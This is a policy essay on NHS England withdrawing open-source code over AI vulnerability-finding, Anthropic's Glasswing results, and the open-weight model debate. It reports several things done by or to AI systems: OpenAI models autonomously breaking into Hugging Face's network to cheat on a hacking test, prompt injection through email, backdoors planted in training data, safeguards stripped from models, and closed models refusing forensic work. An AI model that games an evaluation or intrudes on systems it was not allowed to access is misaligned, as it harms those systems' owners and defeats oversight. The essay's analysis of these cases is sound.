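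On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before models like it became widely available. The Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit with early access, found vulnerabilities in open-source NHS software, and its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, alerted NHS England. He thought they could seriously affect services the public uses, but he told HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, that the flaws were "not unique to the NHS" and that hiding code "will not improve security".

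NHS England issued a guidance note, SDLC-8, on 29 April. From 11 May every repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) had to be private by default. Teams had a week to ask for an exemption, and an engineering board would grant one only for "an explicit and exceptional need". A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary.

It is unclear how much code NHS England withdrew. Terence Eden, who used to run open-technology policy at NHSX, put the number of closed repositories at nearly 200 in mid-May. OpenSSF found that reported figures on 17 May ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. NHS England published no list, and its code was spread over four GitHub accounts, according to Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* (2026), so the counts may have covered different sets of repositories.

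### The argument for closing the code

The guidance makes a stronger argument than its critics usually acknowledge. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes its warning that public repositories expose "architectural decisions, configuration detail, and contextual information", as well as code, to models that can take in and reason about very large amounts of it. Where a human attacker has to choose what to read, a model can read hundreds of repositories and may notice that a setting mentioned in one makes a harmless-looking mistake in another dangerous.

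The WannaCry attack in 2017 had also given the health service reason to doubt that it could repair flaws quickly. If few outsiders were reading the code, the health service would lose little by hiding it. Saif Abed, who advises on health-service security, called the closure "a sensible temporary step", though he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow.

Whether closure works depends on timing. Suppose an attacker and the service's own staff start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs $T_{\text{open}}$ days if he can read the code and $T_{\text{closed}}$ days, which is longer, if he cannot. The staff need $D$ days to find the flaw and install a repair. Hiding the code prevents the attack only if

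$$T_{\text{open}} < D < T_{\text{closed}}.$$

As an invented example, if an attacker needs two days to exploit a flaw with the code and twenty without it, closing the code protects a service whose staff need ten days to repair the flaw. It makes no difference if they need one day or ninety. NHS England gets this benefit only if its staff use the extra time to look for flaws, and only if closing the code does not lengthen $D$ by shutting out people who would have reported the flaw.

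Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, had given much the same reasons for closing its code earlier in April. Pumfleet, one of its founders, wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that open source was "increasingly like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He added that each of the new AI scanning services found different flaws, so the company could not tell when it had found them all. Cal.com's position was stronger than NHS England's in one respect, because it had already rewritten important parts of its working product, including the code that handles logins and customers' data. The version it left open for hobbyists therefore revealed less about the working product.

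The company also cited a claim by Hex Security that open-source applications are "five to ten times easier to exploit" than closed ones. Hex sells AI security testing, so it benefits when companies are frightened, and the ratio means little unless one knows which applications Hex compared and how.

### The Government Digital Service's reply

Critics responded quickly with an open letter against the closure, which had 74 signatures in its first days and more than 2,000 by mid-May. On 14 May the Government Digital Service published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which is plainly a reply to NHS England, though it does not name the organisation. The reply makes five main points, some stronger than others.

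NHS England was trying to stop attackers from finding flaws in its code. It had not claimed that publishing code creates flaws, which exist whether or not the code is public. Keeping a repository private can, however, make its owners less anxious to fix them.

Hiding code that has already been public may achieve little, because other people have copies. This is a strong argument against the May closures. In August, Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) described a public archive of withdrawn government repositories, compiled by a programmer called Jonty, and found it "more a collection of flotsam and jetsam than a trove of state secrets". The argument weakens with time, though, because an old copy becomes less useful to an attacker after each rewrite, and outsiders have no copies of code written since the closure.

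Attackers can also probe a running service or take apart a compiled program, the machine-readable version that users receive. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that AI is making it easier to work out what compiled programs do, so secrecy protects closed products less than it used to. (Hugging Face hosts open AI models, so it has an interest too.) This matters a good deal for phone apps and medical device software, but less for a web service, because most of its code never leaves the server. An attacker has to send requests to the service and study the replies, which is slower and gives the operators a chance to detect the attack.

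The fourth point, that defenders can use the same AI tools, is true. NHS England's staff can run a model on private code just as well as on public code, but withdrawing the code loses the help of outsiders. The Software Stewardship Lab was one of those outsiders, and NHS England responded to its warning by withdrawing code, which makes similar warnings harder to produce.

The last point, that the speed of repair matters most, seems right to me only in the sense that, by the inequality above, a service that gets $D$ below $T_{\text{open}}$ is safe from that flaw whether its code is open or closed.

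The guidance therefore asks departments to set deadlines for repairs, name an owner for each repository and give outsiders a way to report flaws. It advises teams that cannot maintain a system to find the staff or retire it. This advice is sound but hard to carry out, since a hospital cannot switch off a screening service while it recruits programmers.

The guidance also accepts part of NHS England's case. It says that publishing code "can modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis", and that AI may increase the effect. It cites "user research" for its view that weak systems and slow repairs matter more, but gives no measurements of attacks, so "modestly" is a judgement. Departments may still close code if they write a short explanation of who the attacker is, what the attacker would gain from publication and how harm would follow. The practical difference is that the government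 requires reasons for closing code, while NHS England requires them for publishing it.

NHS England's blanket rule is hard to defend even on its own reasoning. According to Eden, most of the repositories held material such as data sets, guidance, research tools and page designs, which could not realistically lead to a security incident. He also points out that NHSX published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the public could download it, and that no security incident resulted. This is only one example, and Eden is defending his own policy. Few NHS projects get as much scrutiny as the app did, but it was also an unusually attractive target.

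The government's guidance did not change NHS England's course. OpenSSF notes that NHS England has considerable independence and that digital standards are enforced inconsistently. On 23 November, *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported no sign of a reversal. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared since the start of September, and about a third of the repositories in four NHS-related organisations had gone since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code, but the list of missing repositories is public, so anyone can check it.

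### What AI has found in open code

NHS England was right that the models had improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached the real website of, say, a bank. The library's developers have since patched it.

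Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source projects.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The outside firms had not reviewed five-sixths of the candidates, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without their review. For these projects, the hard part is now everything that comes after finding a flaw, rather than finding it, as Torvalds thought.

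Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had told them about, and that some had asked it to slow down. The delay was partly because the usual 90-day period before publication had not ended. That explanation was still reasonable in June, when Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it, but it had become less convincing by November.

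A harsher assessment by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since early September. Anthropic names a project in the ledger only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the gap between 217 and 629. VulnCheck also treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings, so the jump suggests poor bookkeeping more than earlier discovery by others.

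Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring and counts against the more alarming predictions of April. It is weaker evidence about the danger of public code, because somebody reported most of these flaws privately before attackers knew of them. Nobody knows how many of the remaining candidates attackers have found for themselves.

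Maintainers' own experience varies a lot. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool built into a vast number of products. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reported that the model had found only one vulnerability in the 178,000 lines it read, and that its report described curl as one of the most thoroughly tested programs of its kind. That looks like good evidence for the value of years of public scrutiny, but one model's result in May did not mean there was little left to find. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the October release would fix 22 more, and that he had brought it forward because one was rather significant.

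In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans whose results go straight to the maintainers. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in an early check of 97 serious findings from 48 projects, 85 met the standard for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was wrong. The results were worse for curl, which joined at the end of October. By VulnCheck's count, its maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities and had accepted six, all minor, with nine still to assess. Checking each rejected report takes time that the maintainers could have spent on a real flaw.

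Open projects with paid staff have done much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find two versions before. Firefox's code is as public as curl's, so the slow repairs elsewhere seem to come mainly from a shortage of people. NHS England employs its own programmers, which makes it more like Mozilla than like a volunteer project.

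Patches for public code also sometimes reach some users before the rest of the public. In October, IBM and Red Hat announced that they had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. They did not name the libraries or say how serious the flaws were, and users outside their programme have to wait for the projects' own releases (Help Net Security, *Java library vulnerabilities*, 2026).

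### Evidence on closed code

Closed code has many flaws too. In the first month of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Not all the partners write closed software, and Anthropic does not say how many of the vulnerabilities were in closed code, but it is safe to assume that a good part of them were.

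These companies gave the model their source code, however. Their results show that secrecy had not kept the code free of flaws, but not that an outsider could have found the same flaws without the source code. The results also suggest that owners of closed code can repair it quickly. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and slower disclosure.

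Outsiders publish few results on closed code because researchers need permission to examine it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for example, covers closed software only where the company has that permission. Criminals examine closed code without permission, but they do not publish how many flaws they find. The list of known flaws is therefore longer for open projects than for closed products partly because of where researchers are allowed to look. An official who compares the two lists could easily conclude that open code is more dangerous.

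There is some evidence that models can attack systems from outside. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which the institute estimated would take a person about twenty hours. But this was one simulated network, and the result does not show how much faster the model would have been with the source code of all the software on it.

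### What would show that closure helps

NHS England could measure that difference. It could take a service whose flaws it has already repaired, put them back in a test copy, and have the same model attack the copy twice with the same budget, once with the repository and once without. The times taken to find the flaws would estimate $T_{\text{open}}$ and $T_{\text{closed}}$, and NHS England's maintenance records should show how long its repairs take. If the typical repair time falls between the two, closing the code gives NHS England time to repair flaws before an attacker finds them. If the model finds the flaws almost as fast without the repository, or repairs take months either way, closing the code doesn't provide that benefit.

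The test would have to cover more than one kind of system, since a phone app and a booking service expose very different things to an attacker. It also wouldn't measure what NHS England lost when outsiders could no longer read its code. To estimate that, NHS England could count the useful reports it received from outsiders before and after May. If there were almost none before, the critics have overstated the loss.

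NHS England could have learned more by closing the repositories in randomly chosen batches and comparing attacks and repair times between batches. Comparing the repositories now closed with those still open is a poor substitute, because teams presumably kept the most harmless ones public.

Any benefit would also have to justify a closure that has lasted over six months, when downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months. The closure was originally justified as a pause while NHS England assessed one restricted model. By September, according to OpenSSF, NHS England had not published an account of the threat it was guarding against. Eden's freedom-of-information request for the discussions behind the decision, made in the spring, was still pending.

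## Open-weight AI models: the policy dispute from GPT-2 to 2026

NHS England hid its code because AI models had become good at finding flaws in it. A separate dispute is over whether developers should let anyone download the models themselves. Supporters of open-weight models have cited open-source software as a precedent since at least 2023. The argument is hard to follow because participants are worried about different things. Some fear that a model will expose its users to attack, and some that criminals will misuse it. Others care mostly about which companies will dominate the market, or about China.

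### GPT-2, Llama and the first appeals to open source

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English, but declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones, and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing.

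The staged release of GPT-2 resembled coordinated disclosure, except that there was no patch to wait for. OpenAI could use the months to study misuse and work on detecting machine-written text, but nothing it learned would make the full model worse at writing spam. People have often called the episode a false alarm since, and as far as anyone can tell they are right, but GPT-2 was so weak by later standards that the episode provides little evidence about stronger models.

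Meta tried a middle course in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta could not disable the copies as it could have disabled a stolen key by replacing it. In June two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to ask how the company had weighed the risks. They pointed out that when asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. Like OpenAI in 2019, the senators were worried about misuse. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

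The supporters of openness who replied were mostly people who knew software. On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI safety summit, Mozilla published a joint statement by researchers and companies. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that public access and scrutiny generally make technology safer. This argument addresses worries about hidden flaws better than it addresses the senators' complaint that LLaMA produced what swindlers requested.

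### What American agencies took from the precedent

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, handled this distinction more carefully in 2024. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons*, written by the officials in charge of the agency's open-source work, divides the harms from AI models according to whether the person running the model wants them. For example, a scammer wants the model to write scam letters, but an electricity company does not want the model it has installed to have a vulnerability.

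CISA thought public study could help with the electricity company's problem much as it helps with software. It expected malicious users like the scammer to get round many of the protections in a model, and wanted defences elsewhere, such as software with fewer flaws for an attacker to exploit. It also recalled a long argument among security specialists over publishing hacking tools that defenders use too. Most of them had concluded that publication does more good than harm, partly because attackers tend to get the tools anyway.

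CISA qualified the argument by warning that someone who receives a model's weights without its training data has "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate any vulnerabilities". Most well-known open-weight models come without that data. Later users of the argument have tended to leave this qualification out.

That July the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now. It assessed marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by closed models and existing tools, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

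Six months later the department did regulate weights, but only unpublished ones. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, unless the developer had published them. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. This second exemption makes some sense, since guarding a model achieves little when foreigners can download a better one. But the rule also let a developer escape the control by publishing the weights, much as the encryption rules had exempted code printed in a book. The department did not think any existing model met the threshold, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded the rule in November 2026,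 according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

By then a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had startled Washington with a cheap and capable open-weight model. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called for "leading open models founded on American values", as quoted by SpaceDaily, and hoped that they would become global standards. Within about two years, American policymakers had shifted their focus from whether open weights were too dangerous to how to produce better ones than China's.

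### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Chinese models already handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to the model they choose.

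Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its unnamed sources described four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence;
- publishing a warning from the NSA and the White House cyber office;
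- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers against Chinese open models.

Colleagues who disliked regulation had stopped all four proposals, but some of those colleagues had since left. The warning and the liability rule would have addressed attacks on a model's American users. The blacklist would have targeted the companies regardless of how secure their models were.

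The White House's public complaint was instead about copying. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration was still defending open models in general. If Moonshot did copy Fable, it would have been just as much a theft if the company had kept Kimi K3's weights private.

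That same week, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was significantly less able to carry out cyberattacks than other leading models, so misuse was not the best argument against it in any case.

### The letter of 24 July

Companies that use open models objected quickly. On 22 July the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies sent a letter citing a survey in which nearly half the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. Two days later 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 70, perhaps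 from an earlier list.

Most of the letter concerns competition. The signatories argued that open weights let a business choose a cheaper model for an easy job, adapt it to its own needs and avoid depending on one supplier. They could have cited the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which told Anthropic to stop foreigners using its newest closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable did not return until 1 July, so customers abroad went nearly three weeks without a product they were paying for. American officials could not have switched off a model that was already running on those customers' own computers.

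On security, the companies wrote that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety might likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. They added that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They argued that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace.

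Microsoft's signature contrasts with Jim Allchin's testimony in 2002. The letter's "can be" is the right strength for a claim about software, because studies comparing open and closed programs found neither consistently more secure. But the signatories used the claim to support open-weight models, where it applies less well. Outsiders with a model's weights can test and alter it, which is useful to researchers, but they cannot read it as they would read code. The letter also omits CISA's condition about training data, and it uses the same argument for flaws in a model and crimes committed with one.

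### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of the letter's argument about access and competition.

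His main worry was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for conquest or repression, whether or not it published the weights. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. To prevent this, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation.

His second worry was that models could be misused in cyber or biological attacks, or could act harmfully on their own. Here he did think open-weight models could be riskier, because developers can hardly monitor them or keep safeguards on them, and cannot withdraw them. But he pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

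Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, though the letter had not put either claim quite so strongly. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting the public would take years even in the best case.

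The companies had drawn their example from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. Both sides may be right about their own example. A model could help defenders on balance in one field and attackers in another, and anyone who releases it has to accept both effects because the weights come as a single file.

Amodei wanted tests before release to settle such questions. Testing is better than assuming the answer, but the results would probably be biased towards caution. A tester can measure in a few weeks how much a model helps a would-be attacker. It is much harder to measure in advance how thousands of outsiders would use the weights to improve everybody's defences. Amodei also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, which means persuading the Chinese government to take part.

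The companies in this argument had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an executive at Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, who welcomed "some price pressure". Forlini suggests that OpenAI had reason to fear officials deciding which models a company may offer, since it had needed to work closely with the government before its June release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, was among those accusing Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model.

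The public statements may also be incomplete. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, and that senior officials had discussed banning American cloud companies from dealing with those rivals before backing off. This does not directly contradict Amodei, since lobbying for sanctions against companies that copy models is different from asking for a ban on open weights, though the difference might be small for a Chinese developer subject to the sanctions.

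### The forensic work after the Hugging Face break-in

Both sides were arguing mostly from principle, but supporters of openness had one recent case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on the day Kimi K3 came out, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's network. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had done it while looking for information that would help them cheat on a test of their hacking ability.

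Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct an attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to closed models over the internet, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Fortune (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. This kept the passwords and other credentials in the log on its network, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

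Sacks concluded that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). JP Schnapper-Casteras, a venture capital firm's lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, used the case to argue that the risks of AI do not divide neatly into open and closed, or American and Chinese. The case supports his argument, since closed American models had done the damage and an open Chinese model had helped to clean it up.

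This is good evidence about security against attack, because a company needs a model that will analyze a break-in while it is happening, preferably one it can run itself. Hugging Face benefited because GLM-5.2 was available and did not refuse, and an attacker would have benefited in the same way. Nobody at the company had to study the model's weights, so the case is not evidence that transparency makes models secure.

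Closed developers could meet part of the need by approving investigators in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. The investigators would still have to send stolen credentials to another company, and a small firm might not think to apply until it was too late. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, was more restrained than some of the people who cited it. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have their own model ready.

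### Government measures up to December 2026

The administration did not ban Chinese models that summer. In early August it completed a voluntary scheme that lets companies submit closed models to the government before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the scheme explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release, and that the question of Chinese models was far from resolved.

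The firmest action so far concerns the government's own computers. Congress's defence bill of December 2025 barred intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, as Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, noted. The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on its models. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, although the government did not publish it until October. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as 26 June.)

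The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek as an online service. It objected that the company's servers are in China, where the state can demand data, and that officials might type sensitive information into its apps. Those are sound reasons to keep civil servants off the service, but they do not apply to an agency that downloads the weights and runs them on a computer in the United States. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or vulnerabilities, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

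The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) made a stronger case on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that small American telephone companies bought despite a 2012 warning. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen thought models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin.

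The chairmen also had newer evidence on misuse than anyone had in July. In September, an American developer had reported that the latest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The chairmen wrote that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They cited public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks that autumn had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

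If those reports are right, some of the misuse officials feared has already happened. As their main remedy, the chairmen wanted to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. But neither step would have stopped the bank robbers, for the reason Amodei gave in July.

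Those bans make more sense as protection against a model that works against its user. The committees warned that Chinese models' security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found this "a bit handwavy", since it could be true of any AI system. The warning is vague, but the concern is reasonable. A buyer cannot rule out a hidden instruction even when the weights are published, and a power company can tolerate fewer errors than a restaurant app. DoorDash, one of the firms the committees questioned, handles the problem by treating all of the models' output as untrusted.

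The committees proposed a "national American open-weight initiative", so they did not object to open models in general. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the initiative would include public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren thought this was the best idea in the report, and notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. But political pressure may reduce the use of Chinese models even without a ban. Cursor, a programming-tool company that had built its own model on one of Moonshot's, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

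Congress has meanwhile focused on chips and the copying of AI models. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes an April bill that would lead to sanctions on companies that improperly distil American models. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) summarises the revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models.

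| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force | Attacks on users; China |
| Government review of closed models before release | Voluntary | Misuse |
| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | China |
| Three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill, not yet law | China |
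| Sanctions for improper distillation | Bill proposed in April | China; competition |
| Minimum safeguards for powerful models | Draft bill | Misuse |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by the House committees' chairmen | Attacks on users; China |

None of these would stop an American business from downloading a Chinese model for ordinary use. The chairmen's recommendations also face a new Congress, because the Democrats won both houses in November.

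China may restrict the supply first. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on advanced AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that these could cover models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. The rules would not cover online access to Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies already have to register, although it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. The draft lends some support to the chairmen's warning about depending on Beijing, because an American company could keep running the weights it had already downloaded but might never get the next version.

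## How far the precedents apply to open-weight AI models

Nobody can withdraw a model file that a customer has already downloaded, which helps customers who fear losing access. But this permanence also weakens the comparison with open-source software, because publishing code makes a program safer mainly when somebody fixes the flaws that readers find and users replace the faulty version.

### A flaw in a library and an ability in a model

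Heartbleed, the missing length check in OpenSSL, can serve as the software case. For the other, suppose a researcher finds that a popular open-weight model can coach an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. (This case is invented.)

Anyone who read OpenSSL's code carefully could have found the mistake, because a few lines plainly failed to do what they should. But researchers cannot tell what a model can do by reading its weights. They have to question it and ask specialists to judge the answers, and a model that answers badly may answer well after someone trains it further.

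A researcher who finds that an open-weight model gives dangerous instructions can report this privately to the developer, as Google's Neel Mehta reported Heartbleed. Mehta's silence protected people until a patch was ready, but the researcher has no patch to wait for before publishing. Even checking that the model's instructions work could be dangerous.

OpenSSL's developers repaired Heartbleed by adding a missing check, and the rest of the program worked as before. Developers whose AI model answers dangerous questions have no equivalent line of code to correct. They can train the model to refuse those questions, try to make it forget the subject, or train a new model from scratch without the dangerous material.

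The most popular websites installed the Heartbleed patch quickly because their owners and customers were in danger. If the developer of an open-weight model manages to produce a safer version, honest users may update too, but they were never going to make a virus, and anyone who wants to make one will keep the old version.

A website that left Heartbleed unpatched mainly endangered its own users, and each site that installed the patch left attackers with one fewer target. If even one malicious user keeps an old copy of an open-weight model, releasing a fixed version leaves the public in about as much danger as before. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, treat this as one of four basic differences between software and language models. The other three are that outsiders cannot reproduce a model's training, cannot easily understand the resulting model and have no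 reliable way to patch it.

Some faults in models resemble Heartbleed. If an AI office assistant obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email, the office using it is the victim and will want a safer version. But the developer still has to produce one, and has no established way to deliver it to people who run their own copies. Some of them will have altered the model so much that the update won't work with their version.

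### What outsiders can read

Zingg and colleagues deliberately consider the best case for openness, a model whose developer has published the weights, the training data and the training code. Suspicious users of open-source software can read the code, build the program themselves and compare the result bit by bit with the copy they were given. That sort of comparison could have exposed the altered release of XZ Utils. Users cannot check a model this way. Its weights are billions of numbers with no clear connection to its outputs, and the training data are too vast for people or automated tools to inspect in enough depth. Even if users could afford to repeat the training, they would almost certainly get different weights, because current methods do not give the same result twice. They therefore have to trust the developer's claim that the published data produced the published model.

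Someone may have tampered with the training data. An attacker can put text on a website that developers are likely to copy, designed to make a model misbehave only when it encounters a certain phrase. A few such documents among many millions may be enough, and they need not look suspicious. Theorists have also shown that a developer could plant a back door that nobody could detect, even with full access to the weights. Even someone who found the poisoned documents could not tell whether the developer had planted them or collected them by accident. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, and the pages at those addresses can change after training.

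The same obscurity hampers attackers, who cannot easily predict what their poisoned text will do. Researchers have built detectors for poisoned models, some of which use the weights, but these detectors often miss poisoning that does not depend on a trigger phrase. Researchers have also developed methods for proving how a developer trained a model. One works for models with about a billion parameters but is not yet practical for the largest. In another, special hardware signs a record of the code and data used in training and the resulting weights. The user would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer more and the developer less. So far, researchers have demonstrated this method only on small models and on further training of existing ones.

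Outsiders also have trouble contributing repairs. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, point out that the chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly send improvements to Linux that benefit all its users. Someone who notices that an open-weight model overuses the word "delve" may suspect that Nigerian English in its training data causes this, but they can't check without the data, and they have no corrected line of code to send to the developer.

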